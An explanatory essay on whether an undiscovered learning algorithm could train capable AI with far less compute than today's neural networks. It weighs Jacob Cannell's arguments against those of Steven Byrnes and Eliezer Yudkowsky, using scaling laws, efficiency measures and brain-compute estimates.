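# Could an undiscovered algorithm for intelligence need far less compute than today's neural networks?

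## What it means for a learning algorithm to be more efficient

The strongest artificial intelligence systems today are neural networks, and training one takes an enormous amount of computation. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 arithmetic operations in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's summary of the International AI Safety Report 2026. Researchers disagree about whether an undiscovered learning algorithm could reach the same abilities with a small fraction of that computation. A learning algorithm is the procedure by which a system changes itself in response to data, as distinct from the knowledge it ends up with.

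The answer matters to anyone trying to forecast or govern AI. Compute (the amount of calculation a system uses) is expensive, and only a few companies can now afford the largest training runs. Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI points out in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) that fast efficiency gains could bring very capable systems much sooner, and that if the methods are easy to copy, people with modest budgets will be able to train such systems soon afterwards.

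### Networks, training and running

An artificial neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by an adjustable weight, adds the products, applies a fixed nonlinear function and passes the result on. The numbers that training adjusts are called parameters, and nearly all of them are weights. The architecture is the network's layout, which training does not change.

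Training begins with random parameters. A language model usually learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. The network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a formula converts the probability of the actual next token into an error score called the loss. The lower that probability, the higher the loss. Backpropagation then calculates how a small change in each parameter would alter the loss, applying the chain rule of calculus one layer at a time from the output back to the input. Gradient descent shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The computer repeats these steps on many batches of text.

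Most large language models use the transformer, an architecture that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. Its distinctive part is attention, which lets the calculation at each position in a text draw on other positions, with weights that the network computes from the text itself. The calculation at a pronoun can therefore use information from a noun hundreds of words earlier. The transformer's main predecessor, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), also learns by gradient descent, but it processes a text one token at a time and has to keep whatever it will use later in a memory of fixed size.

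Researchers count compute in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, and write the rate as FLOP/s. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, the convention that *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) uses. Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, according to the survey *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026). Its training therefore took roughly 6 × 10^23 FLOP.

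Running a finished model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token. This is less than training takes, because there is no backpropagation, but it recurs with every use. Developers can use more compute in training to reduce the compute needed to run a model, or the reverse. Patel and Han estimate that frontier models are trained on up to 100 times as much data as would be best if only training compute mattered, because a smaller model with more training takes less compute to run. Reasoning models get more ability out of a given amount of training by using more compute on each answer, writing out long chains of intermediate steps first. The dispute about undiscovered algorithms is mostly about training compute, though a method that needed little compute to train but a huge amount to run would be of limited use.

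### Compute-equivalent gain

Suppose method A needs 10^23 FLOP of training to reach a certain score on a test, and method B needs 10^21 to reach the same score. The compute-equivalent gain of B over A is then 100, or two orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Davidson, Denain and colleagues introduced the term in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) to express how much extra training compute would match an improvement made after training. They looked for cases in which a small model with the improvement beat a larger one without it.

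A single number like 100 can mislead, and scaling laws show why. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's error to its compute, size and data. DeepMind's Chinchilla work produced a well-known one, which Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give as:

loss = 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28 + 1.69

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the loss due to the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove. The other two terms shrink slowly as the model and its data grow. Even with the best split of compute between model size and data, halving their sum takes about 90 times as much compute.

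A law of this kind is a straight line on a graph of distance to the floor against compute, if both axes are logarithmic. A better algorithm may shift the line sideways, which gives the same gain at every level of performance. It may also make the line steeper. In the invented figures below, B has the steeper line, and the middle row is the earlier example.

| Performance | Compute with A (FLOP) | Compute with B (FLOP) | Gain |
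|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10^21 | 10^20 | 10 |
| Middle | 10^23 | 10^21 | 100 |
| High | 10^25 | 10^22 | 1,000 |

At a performance level lower than the one in the table's first row, the two methods would tie, each needing 10^19 FLOP. With less compute than that, B performs worse.

Something like this seems to have happened with the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues trained small LSTMs and small transformers on the same web text and found that the transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach one level of loss and 29 times less to reach a lower one. They therefore define the gain as a function, f(C), where the new method needs compute C/f(C) to match the old method with compute C. An improvement is scale-dependent if f(C) grows with C. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) calls such improvements compute-dependent.

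The function is also undefined if method A levels off below the required performance, because no amount of compute will get it there. If today's networks could never acquire some human ability at any scale, as some people may think, then the advantage of an algorithm that could acquire it can't be expressed as "a thousand times less compute."

The measured gain in efficiency also depends on which test is used and which compute is counted. Patel and Han measured gains on a set of fairly easy question-answering benchmarks, and they expect that coding or problem-solving tests would have given very different figures. The choice of what compute to count matters in distillation, where a small model trains on the outputs of a large one, called its teacher. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the teacher's training compute. The apparent gain of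 more than thirtyfold disappears when the teacher's own training is included, as it should be, because distillation requires a teacher. The kind of algorithm in question would have to need far less compute without relying on a larger model that had already been trained.

### Efficiency in compute, data, energy and usefulness

People who call one learner more efficient than another may mean quite different quantities. Jacob Cannell's essay *Brain Efficiency* opens by separating six of them, four of which cause most of the confusion in this debate.

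Compute efficiency, defined above, differs from data efficiency (or sample efficiency), which is how little data a learner needs to reach a given performance. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) measures data efficiency much as others measure compute-equivalent gain. If the standard recipe would need 500 million tokens to match what a new recipe achieves with 100 million, the new recipe is five times as data-efficient. Training compute is the number of examples processed times the compute used on each, so a learner that needs fewer examples also saves compute, unless it uses proportionately more on each one. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) splits the progress of image classifiers into these two factors.

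Energy efficiency depends heavily on the hardware. Gundlach and colleagues note that FlashAttention, a way of organising the transformer's attention calculation on a chip, saves time and electricity without changing the FLOP count. *Brain Efficiency* puts the brain's power use at about 10 watts, but we can't infer from that alone how many operations the brain performs.

Usefulness, or how well what a system has learned suits the tasks people care about, is the hardest of the four to measure. Patel and Han trained models on the Pile, which includes medical papers, computer code, legal opinions and patents. These models did worse on their benchmarks than models trained on ordinary web pages. Their explanation is that little of what a model learns from patents helps with everyday questions in English. Learning it still used compute. A learner that focused on the useful material could look far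 more efficient on such a test without being any better at learning in general.

Diffusion language models show that a learning algorithm can be more efficient by one measure and less efficient by another. A standard language model predicts each token from the tokens before it. A masked diffusion model is trained to predict a random share of the tokens, which are hidden, from the remaining tokens on either side. When each text appears only once in training, diffusion models need up to 16 times as much compute as standard ones to reach the same loss.

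Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, suspected that this comparison mixed up compute with data. They gave both kinds of model the same transformer backbone and trained them repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens of text. The standard models reached their best loss, 3.71, after about 50 passes, then got worse on new text as they overfitted the training text. The diffusion models were still improving at 500 passes, with a loss of 3.55. So diffusion models learn more from a limited supply of text, but standard models are the better choice when compute is the constraint. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) puts the extra training compute that diffusion models need to reach their best performance at more than a hundredfold.

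The advantage may not come from diffusion itself. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) traces most of it to randomly dropping tokens, and reports that standard models do as well or better with suitable dropout and weight decay. Prabhudesai and colleagues had tried similar measures on standard models without success. Either way, ordinary transformers can also use more compute to learn from less data. Kim and colleagues got 3.75 times the data efficiency by training five models and averaging their predictions. Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, reached 12.9 times, but it took 960 passes over the data.

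The most popular comparison between people and machines is about how much data they learn from. *The data black hole at the center of AI* (Patel, 2026) estimates that a person takes in perhaps 200 million words before adulthood. A frontier model takes in tens or hundreds of trillions of tokens. This comparison doesn't show how much computation a brain spends on each word.

### Dividing the question

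"Could an undiscovered algorithm need far less compute?" runs together three questions that can have different answers:

1. Does a much more efficient learning algorithm exist?
2. Could people, or AI systems, find it?
3. How much more efficient would it be?

A more efficient learning algorithm could exist even if nobody ever finds it. Headroom is the factor by which the best possible learning algorithm would outperform the best one now known. Decades of failure to find a better algorithm count against its existence only to the extent that the search would have succeeded by now if one existed, a probability that can be called search coverage. It is consistent to believe that the headroom is vast and that nobody will reach it for a century.

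Scale-dependent improvements are hard to find because researchers test new ideas on small models, as large ones are too expensive. Method B in the table above would have failed any trial below 10^19 FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some algorithms reduce performance at small scales and improve it at large ones.

"Far less compute" is vague without a number. A leading AI chip from 2022 has a peak rate of roughly 10^15 FLOP/s. If 100,000 such chips ran at that rate without interruption, they would complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about twelve days. With an algorithm 10 times as efficient, the same cluster would finish in 28 hours. With a gain of 1,000, a thousand chips could finish in 28 hours, and with a gain of 1,000,000, a single chip could. A tenfold gain would change the budgets of companies that already train large models, while a millionfold gain would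 let a hobbyist train systems as strong as today's best. Evidence for a tenfold gain is very weak evidence for a millionfold one.

Sources differ on what counts as a different algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues use the word for anything from a new architecture to a new ratio of data to parameters. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, is stricter. He separates changes to the core learning method from better data and from tuning to particular hardware. He also distinguishes all three from paradigm shifts, in which people try to do something different rather than do the same thing more efficiently.

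For this question, it is most useful to distinguish algorithms by how they learn. A network with a better activation function or better-tuned gradient descent is an improved neural network. A system that adjusted its connections by some rule other than gradient descent, or that learned by writing and revising programs, would be using a different algorithm. The move from LSTM to transformer is harder to classify because it changed the architecture but not the way the network learns. Better data is not an algorithm, even if it saves a lot of compute.

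On this definition, an undiscovered algorithm could still use a neural network. The brain is a network of neurons, and neuroscientists have not established what rule it uses to change its connections. If that rule is not gradient descent and needs much less compute, the undiscovered algorithm would be a way of training neural networks. The long record of other methods losing to neural networks is therefore evidence against only some of the candidates. Believers in an undiscovered algorithm may be tempted to call every future improvement a new algorithm, which would make their claim impossible to disprove.

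## The view that the search has already found the main method

Jacob Cannell has made one of the fullest cases that no far better learning algorithm remains to be found. He was responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who believes the human brain's software is less than 1% as efficient as it could be, which would let a self-improving AI improve greatly without new hardware. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023), Cannell replied that intelligence has one fairly obvious "algorithmic signature", approximate Bayesian inference. He thinks evolution found it several times, researchers had worked out much of it by the 1990s, and what remains is a matter of compute.

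### Bayesian inference and neural networks

Bayesian inference is a rule for changing beliefs in response to evidence. The learner gives each hypothesis a starting probability (the prior), multiplies it by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a coin is either fair or weighted to land heads 90% of the time, with equal prior probability. After three heads in a row, the products are 0.5 × 0.125 for the fair coin and 0.5 × 0.729 for the weighted coin. Rescaling them raises the probability that the coin is weighted from 50% to 85%.

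In a neural network, every possible setting of the parameters is a hypothesis about the data, and no computer could go through them all. Training by gradient descent approximates the calculation by finding one good hypothesis instead of assigning a probability to every hypothesis. For a language model, the setting with the lowest loss is the one that makes the training text most probable. Developers often add a penalty on large weights, which acts as a prior.

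This is a reasonable description of what successful learners have in common, but we can infer little from it about how much compute they need. AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that treats every computer program as a hypothesis, fits the description too, and Cannell himself calls it "dumb as a rock in any practical sense" in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015). Two algorithms could both approximate Bayesian inference even if one used a million times as much compute as the other. Cannell therefore needs a further argument that nobody will find an approximation that uses much less compute than the one we have.

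### The argument from two searches

He gives that argument in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023), where "foom" means an AI improving itself by orders of magnitude within hours or days. Set out in steps, with one premise that he leaves unstated, it runs:

1. To act effectively in a complicated world, a system has to predict the consequences of its actions. Learning to do this means approximating Bayesian inference, which takes a lot of compute.
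2. Evolution tried out circuits for intelligence over hundreds of millions of years and reached similar general solutions in distantly related animals.
3. Researchers have repeated much of that search at higher speed and reached the same solution, neural networks that approximate Bayesian inference.
4. If a general method many orders of magnitude more efficient existed, these searches would probably have come across it. (This is the unstated premise, and it carries the weight.)
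5. So the chance that such a method exists and will suddenly turn up is low.

Several newer architectures match the transformer without clearly beating it, which fits this view. Cannell adds a reason to doubt that a much better design exists. It would have to lie in a rare, isolated region of the space of designs, be fully general, and run well on chips that manufacturers increasingly build for neural networks. But both searches would probably miss a design in such a region, because evolution makes small changes to animals that already work and researchers mostly build on each other's successes.

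The argument also depends on whether researchers searched independently of evolution. Cannell writes that they "copied/replicated" much of evolution's exploration, and he describes today's networks as brain-inspired. If they copied evolution's method, their agreement with evolution adds little evidence that the method is the main one. They may have copied it poorly, though. Artificial networks descend from a model of nerve cells by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, and the science historian Matthew Cobb calls their original framework "complete rubbish" in Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025). If Cobb is right, researchers had to find most of what works for themselves, but it is then harder to argue that they found the same method as evolution.

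Cannell supports his argument with the history of video games. Each new generation of graphics hardware allowed new software techniques, and programmers took only a few years to learn to use nearly all of its capacity. No engineer is likely to get a modern game engine running on an Atari 2600. If software usually catches up this fast, AI researchers may already be close to the best that current chips allow. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because game programmers knew what they wanted on the screen and could see immediately whether they had achieved it. Researchers looking for a learning algorithm have no such target, and an improvement that works only at large scale can fail every small trial they run.

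Cannell has a better reply to one of Yudkowsky's own examples, AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that surpassed all human knowledge of the board game Go after about a day of playing against itself. Cannell points out that it used 5,000 of Google's AI chips and played far more games than any expert plays in a lifetime, so it was no more data-efficient than a person. Go is also simple enough for a small network to model, so most of a large brain would be wasted on it.

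### One learning algorithm or many modules

Cannell's 2015 essay defends the universal learning hypothesis, which holds that the brain learns all its significant mental algorithms during life, and that only the learning and reward machinery, a rough initial layout and a small library of simple circuits are innate. The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby proposed the rival hypothesis, evolved modularity. They see the mind as a collection of specialised programs that natural selection built for particular problems, such as recognising faces, choosing mates and watching for predators. If they are right, human intelligence has no single main method for researchers to find.

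The best evidence for universal learning comes from brains with unusual inputs. In 2000, Sharma and colleagues redirected nerves from the eyes of ferrets to the auditory cortex, which normally handles hearing. The auditory cortex developed the edge detectors typical of visual cortex, and the ferrets could see with it, though less well than normal. Some blind people navigate by making clicks and listening for the echoes. Thaler and colleagues scanned their brains in 2011 and found that they process the echoes mostly in what would normally be visual cortex. Cannell also argues from the size of the genome. The human brain's first visual area alone has about 200 million neurons, and the genome is far too small to specify each of their connections, so it can only describe a repeating pattern, which experience then fills in.

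The pure form of the hypothesis has problems. Specialised areas appear in the same places in nearly every human brain, and Cannell grants that this looks like evidence for modules. He answers that location could explain it, since the area nearest to the input from the eyes would naturally become the visual one. Some mammals can also do complicated things almost immediately after birth, and some people never recover an ability, such as recognising faces, after brain damage. Still, the ferret and echolocation results are strong evidence against a cortex made of fixed, purpose-built programs.

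Vast.ai, the company that Cannell founded and runs, argued in *A Decade Later* (2025) that progress in AI since 2015 had validated his essay. The success of large networks with little built-in knowledge fits universal learning much better than evolved modularity, but it doesn't show that the universal algorithm is efficient. Byrnes, in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), agrees that the cortex is more or less one uniform learning algorithm, but expects a huge improvement over current AI because nobody knows what that algorithm is.

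### Ability in proportion to compute

If one simple method is enough, differences in ability should come mainly from differences in scale. Cannell put this as a formula in 2022:

ability ∝ P = C × T

C is the number of operations in each cycle and T is the number of cycles spent learning, so P is total training compute. For a brain, he multiplies the number of synapses (connections between neurons) by about 100 cycles per second and by the time the animal takes to mature. A honey bee has roughly 10^9 synapses and matures in about 10^6 seconds, which gives 10^17 operations. He then looks for AI systems with similar totals.

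| Brain or brain region | Operations | AI system | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honey bee, whole brain | 10^17 | AlexNet (2012), which classifies images | 5 × 10^17 |
| Owl monkey, visual cortex | 10^21 | CLIP (2021), a general vision model | 10^21 |
| Human, language areas | 10^24 | Chinchilla (2022), a language model | 6 × 10^23 |

The figure for a whole human brain is about 10^25. Cannell argues that people have no special ingredient that other primates lack, only a brain about three times as large and a childhood about three times as long, which together give roughly ten times the training compute. On this account, the extra compute was enough for language, which let each generation learn from all the earlier ones.

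The pattern is suggestive, but it can't settle whether an undiscovered algorithm could need a hundred or a thousand times less compute. Cannell's full list runs from a roundworm at 10^11 operations to a human at 10^25, and over fourteen orders of magnitude, an error of two orders of magnitude would be hard to notice. The ranking also rests on judgement, because nobody has a test that both a bee and an image classifier could take. Most importantly, every AI system he ranks is a neural network trained by gradient descent or something close to it, so the comparison shows roughly how much ability that method gains from more compute. Cannell limits the formula to architectures that are "sufficiently flexible and efficient", and an undiscovered algorithm might get far more ability from each operation.

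### Millidge on the cortex

Beren Millidge, who has worked on both neuroscience and machine learning, reportedly wrote that machine-learning models have "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". People who side with Cannell cite this as expert support. Millidge's calculations in *The scale of the brain vs machine learning* (2022) partly support the claim.

He treats each synapse as roughly equivalent to one parameter. The human cortex has about 16 billion neurons with perhaps 1,000 synapses each, which gives 16 trillion parameters. Two regions that specialise in language, Broca's and Wernicke's areas, take up at most around 6% of the cortex, and he estimates that they have 400 to 700 billion parameters. Google's PaLM, one of the largest language models of the time, had 540 billion. He judges such models to be within about an order of magnitude of human language ability, and concludes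 that brains and networks get similar performance from a similar number of parameters.

Hearing fits this pattern less well. The same method gives the auditory cortex 700 billion to a trillion parameters, but OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper, with 1.2 billion, transcribed speech almost as well as people do. Millidge writes that either the brain is very inefficient at this or it does much more with sound than current models do. The second explanation seems likely, as people also locate sounds, follow music and recognise voices. Even if the brain and the models needed the same number of parameters, that wouldn't show how much compute it takes to learn them.

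On the learning algorithm itself, Millidge believes "there are better algorithms out there," though he admits he is inclined to think so. He thinks the brain probably does not use backpropagation and probably learns more from each piece of data than current networks do. He guesses that the brain's method is worse than backpropagation, because backpropagation is already so efficient. But the brain's method could also be better, because it has been under intense evolutionary pressure to improve.

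Some of Millidge's other work gives Cannell more support. Predictive coding is a theory in which each layer of neurons predicts the activity of the layer below and adjusts itself to reduce its errors. Scott Alexander, in *Unifying Predictive Coding With Backpropagation*, calls it the most plausible current theory of how the brain works, and links to a paper, with Millidge as lead author, showing that it can approximate backpropagation. If the brain does learn this way, evolution and engineers found nearly the same method. Kevin Nejad and colleagues at the University of Oxford have also built a model of the cortex whose layers carry out self-supervised learning, as language models do when they predict the next token. Both results show that brain-like circuits could learn much as artificial networks do, but neuroscientists would still have to show that real brains do.

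### A different balance of size and data

Cannell concedes that today's networks need not be on "the final scaling curve". He estimates that a brain processes perhaps 10 tokens per second, or only about 10 billion in 30 years of training. GPT-4 may have trained on a thousand times as many. With the same compute, a developer could train a brain-sized network on one lifetime of data or a network a hundredth of that size on a hundred times as much data, but the results would differ. He thought GPT-4 had far more stored knowledge than any one person but lacked much of an expert's ability to reason about new problems.

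In the Chinchilla scaling law, training on 10 billion tokens, taken here as a lifetime of text, leaves a data term of 410.7 / (10^10)^0.28, or about 0.65, on top of the 1.69 that no model can remove. The loss therefore can't fall below about 2.34, however large the network. A smaller transformer with a sensible balance of size and data reaches that loss with only about 10^21 FLOP, so a brain-sized transformer that read a lifetime of text once would waste nearly all its compute. People also learn from sight, sound and action, and they can go over the same material many times. Even so, if they really do learn so much from so little, their learning probably follows a different scaling law, and researchers may not have found the procedure behind it.

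### The prediction and the models of late 2026

Based on this view, Cannell predicted that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities, would take about as much training compute as GPT-4, and that superintelligence would take far more. He thought GPT-4, which he called "proto-AGI", had used about 10^25 FLOP, and he estimated that human-level AI would take 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP.

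The largest training runs probably passed the top of that range in 2025. At the rental prices Cannell quoted in 2023, 10^26 FLOP would cost somewhat over $20 million on chips running constantly at their peak rate. Real projects cost much more because chips are often idle while data reaches them, and developers run many experiments first.

The strongest models of late 2026 often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Byrnes sets a higher standard for AGI. It must be able to found a company and build it up to $1 billion in yearly revenue without human help, which no model is known to have done.

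Neither GPT-4's compute nor ten times as much was enough to meet Byrnes's standard. The models of 2026 arguably meet a looser one, such as matching professionals on most well-defined intellectual tasks. By that standard, Cannell's estimate of the compute needed was perhaps 10 to 100 times too low, which is respectable for a forecast based on counting synapses. However, developers had improved their algorithms and data since 2023, and would have needed even more compute with that year's methods. Cannell also gave a 75% chance of AGI by 2032, and it is too early to call that forecast wrong.

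The comparison with one human lifetime may be unfair. Cannell describes training on internet text as partly a distillation of human minds, and in distillation the teacher's compute ought to count. People also learn from other people's words, but from far fewer of them. A network that had to discover everything in its training data for itself might need vastly more compute than a child does.

Even if the prediction had come out exactly right, it would show only that brains and neural networks need similar amounts of compute to reach similar abilities. Both could still be a thousand times less efficient than the best possible learner.

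### Gains that Cannell allows

Cannell says in a footnote that he has found potential for "perhaps a few OOM [orders of magnitude] improvement here or there", but he suspects that much of this will be needed just to reach powerful AGI. His view is therefore compatible with gains of 10 to 100 times, especially if they come gradually.

His arithmetic suggests one place to look for them. Most of a brain's synapses are inactive at any moment, and he counts about 10^14 operations per second for those in use. An ordinary network, which calculates every connection, including the inactive ones, would need perhaps 10^16 FLOP/s to do the same work. An algorithm that skipped the inactive connections on ordinary chips might avoid some of that hundredfold increase in compute.

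Cannell considers a sudden gain of many orders of magnitude very unlikely. He would take the possibility more seriously if someone matched the brain's performance with compute near the bottom of his range. But he thinks anyone with a detailed plan for matching the brain with less than 10^24 FLOP should keep it secret, and he says he is withholding some of his own evidence for similar reasons. If other researchers do the same, the lack of a published plan is weaker evidence that none exists.

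## The view that a far better algorithm is still undiscovered

Steven Byrnes and Eliezer Yudkowsky both believe that an undiscovered algorithm could need far less compute than today's neural networks. Byrnes, who works on the safety of possible future AI that learns as the brain does, thinks the brain already runs such an algorithm and nobody has worked out what it is. On his view, researchers could find it by understanding the brain. Yudkowsky thinks the brain's own algorithm is also far from the best possible, which would leave much more room for improvement.

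### The cortex as an existence proof

In *Foom & Doom 1* (June 2025), Byrnes starts from the cortex, the folded outer part of the brain, which he describes as more or less "a uniform randomly-initialized learning algorithm". The cortex has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of different cell types. It contains very little knowledge at birth, like a neural network before training. On this view, human intelligence comes mainly from one procedure repeated many times, and anyone who found that procedure would have its main ingredient.

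For readers who doubt that the cortex is uniform, Byrnes argues from the whole brain instead. Its algorithm has to fit in the genome, which has only about 25,000 genes and must also specify the rest of the body, including hair follicles. Little evolution separates us from chimpanzees, yet the same kind of brain, without modification, invented science, computers and rockets, which have no obvious connection to survival on the African savannah. Byrnes concludes that the algorithm must be very general, since a collection of instincts for ancestral problems could hardly do that.

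The last step in Byrnes's argument is that nobody knows how the cortex works. Neuroscientists have proposed dozens of conflicting theories of what its six layers do. If one of them were correct and complete, programmers could turn it into software that sees, speaks, reasons and starts companies, but the existing simulations are only toy models. Byrnes concludes that a very different learning algorithm is still undiscovered, and that such discoveries can take a long time.

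Most neuroscientists would accept that they don't understand the brain. Megha Sehgal of the University of California, Los Angeles, says in the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Will we ever understand the brain?* that "we barely understand how a single neuron computes information". But this also means that nobody knows whether the cortex's algorithm is very different from those used in today's neural networks. It could be a biological version of a familiar algorithm that neuroscientists have failed to recognise. Cannell's *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* noted that some deep networks develop internal representations resembling those in the corresponding parts of the cortex.

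Human achievements are good evidence that the brain's algorithm is general, but weaker evidence about how much compute it needs. No single brain invented the rocket from nothing, and an estimate based on one lifetime leaves out the compute used by that person's teachers, much as the compute used to train a distilled model leaves out what was used to train its teacher model. This weakens Byrnes's case only partly, because a brain-like AI could learn from the same teachers by reading, but it means his figures are for an AI that has access to existing human knowledge.

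### How uniform the cortex is

Many neuroscientists have treated the uniformity of the cortex as more or less a fact, according to *On Reverse Engineering in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences* (2012). The strong version of this view is that the cortex consists of repeated columns with the same basic wiring, and that every area performs the same or similar operations on different inputs. In *Toward a Universal Cortical Algorithm*, Ferrier (2014) accepts that areas differ in connections, cell density and thickness, but argues that the similarities between areas, and between species, are great enough to suggest a common template. Areas that normally handle vision and language can also take over some of each other's work.

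The rewired ferrets described earlier are among the most cited evidence, but they show less than people often claim. *Frequently Asked Questions for: The Atoms of Neural Computation* (2014) points out that the experiments involved only sensory areas, which could share a pattern recogniser while the rest of the cortex works differently. The rewired auditory cortex also kept some of its original properties. By 2014, nobody seemed to have published a successful attempt to send visual input to a less similar area, such as the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning. Byrnes wants to explain abilities that are much closer to planning than to edge detection.

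More recent papers also stress the differences between cortical areas. *Learning Principles for Overcoming Non-ideal Factors in Brain* (2026) describes the cortex as a "highly structured, pre-wired computer" in which each area has its own arrangement of neurons. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) argues that recurring circuits needn't perform the same computation everywhere.

Much of this is compatible with Byrnes's view. One learning rule could run with different settings in different areas, just as engineers choose different layer sizes and learning rates for different networks. He expects a small team to find suitable settings by trial and error. His view would be harder to defend if the frontal areas learned by a different principle, which remains possible.

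Even complete uniformity wouldn't show that the cortex has a better algorithm. Cannell also believes the cortex is nearly uniform, but he draws the opposite conclusion. Transformers are already uniform, since each is a stack of nearly identical blocks and developers use the same design for text, images and sound, so uniformity can't be what they lack compared with human intelligence. *The Giant Hippocampus* contrasts this uniformity with the specialised cortex.

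### What fits in a genome

The human genome has about 3 billion letters. Each is one of four, so it carries two bits, and the whole genome holds about 750 megabytes. A short program that defines and trains a transformer might take 20 kilobytes, not counting the software libraries it uses. If only 1% of the genome described the brain's learning algorithm, that would be 7.5 megabytes, nearly 400 times the size of the transformer program. The genome is therefore too small to specify a lifetime of knowledge, but large enough to specify a learning algorithm far more complicated than a transformer.

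An algorithm with a short description can still need a lot of compute. AIXI, for example, is simple to define, but no computer could run it. The size of the genome limits how much there is to discover about the brain's algorithm, but we can infer almost nothing from it about how many operations the algorithm needs.

Some readers of Byrnes's essay found it odd to infer a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" from the brain. In Quanta Magazine, Christof Koch of the Allen Institute calls the brain "the most complex piece of active matter in the known universe". A language model is better proof that a simple method can produce intelligent behaviour, since attention, backpropagation and gradient descent each take about a page to explain.

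Byrnes's best answer is that complicated hardware can carry out a simple procedure. For example, a pocket calculator's chip uses thousands of transistors to multiply numbers. We can tell that the calculator's procedure is simple because we know what multiplication is. Nobody can yet say what procedure the cortex carries out, so it is a guess that the procedure is simple.

His argument about compute could hold without that guess, since a complicated algorithm might still use few operations, though it would be harder to find and build. Simplicity matters more for his forecast that this kind of AI would need only 0 to 30 person-years of further research to go from its first impressive results to superintelligence.

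### One graphics card

Byrnes guesses that human-level AI running at human speed will need something like one consumer gaming card, even for training from scratch. He separately says training will take 1,000 times less compute than language models used in 2022, and his reference point is GPT-4, at 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The two claims give different totals.

Byrnes means Nvidia's RTX 4090 card, which performs 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s. His estimate for the brain comes from his earlier essay *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). He starts from a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith and counts the electrical pulses (spikes) that pass through synapses. The brain has 10^14 synapses, and each passes a spike every ten seconds on average, which makes 10^13 spikes through synapses per second. Byrnes allows for up to 10^14 and counts each as one FLOP, which gives at most 10^14 FLOP/s.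 Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds.

| Basis of the estimate | Training compute (FLOP) | Reduction from GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10^25 | 1 |
| Brain at 10^14 FLOP/s for 10^9 seconds | 10^23 | 200 |
| Byrnes's "1,000 times less" | 2 × 10^22 | 1,000 |
| One RTX 4090 for a year | 2.6 × 10^21 | 7,700 |

In the last column, Byrnes compares a future system with a weaker existing one, since GPT-4 can't do everything a person can. The column therefore doesn't show a compute-equivalent gain.

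At its peak rate, a single card would take about seven and a half years to perform 2 × 10^22 operations. Byrnes says in a footnote that training on one card might take "many months", but that he expects researchers to use something like ten H100s, which are data-centre chips. Ten H100s, at 10^15 FLOP/s each, would finish in 23 days, close to the couple of weeks he has in mind. His thousandfold figure therefore fits a small cluster well, but it fits a single card only if researchers are willing to wait years for training to finish.

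The larger problem is that these totals are smaller than the brain's. One card could run the brain's estimated 10^14 FLOP/s at roughly human speed, so a 30-year upbringing would take it almost 40 years. To train in one year on that card, the software would have to use about 38 times fewer operations than the brain estimate. Even the thousandfold figure requires about 5 times fewer. Running many experiences in parallel on more chips saves time but doesn't reduce the total number of operations.

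Part of the saving could come from a shorter period of learning. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*, a 2021 essay, Byrnes observes that the smartest 15-year-olds program better than most adults, and that they haven't spent every minute learning. He expects the rest of the saving to come from writing the algorithm directly for computer chips instead of imitating neurons, which he thinks might cut the compute by a factor of 100. With the full hundredfold reduction, a lifetime of learning would take 10^21 FLOP, which the card could finish in under five months, and his figures would be consistent with each other.

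He admits that he gives no justification for the number 100, but he illustrates the idea with examples. A laptop can multiply two numbers in a few steps, but it takes far longer to get the same answer by simulating a pocket calculator's chip transistor by transistor. Some circuits of perhaps 30 neurons produce a steady rhythm by passing activity around in a loop, and a programmer could replace such a circuit with one line of code for a sine wave. A nearly perfect emulator of a 3-megahertz Nintendo console from 1990 struggled on a 3-gigahertz PC, though rougher emulators had worked well enough on 25-megahertz PCs.

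These examples show that detailed simulation wastes compute, but Byrnes's brain estimate doesn't assume a detailed simulation. It counts one FLOP per synaptic event, which is about the least possible, much as a rough console imitation ignores the individual transistors. For the estimate to fall by another factor of 100, most synaptic events would have to be redundant, or whole groups of them would have to reduce to simple formulas, as in the rhythm circuit. That could be true of parts of the brain, but nobody has shown it for the cortex.

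His two main claims are also in some tension. If neuroscientists barely understand what one neuron computes, it is hard to be confident that a spike through a synapse is equivalent to only one FLOP. The top of Carlsmith's range is 10^15 spikes through synapses per second at 100 FLOP each, which would put a human lifetime at 10^26 FLOP, about as much as the largest training runs of 2025. On that estimate, the brain no longer proves that intelligence is possible with much less compute.

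### Where the saving would come from

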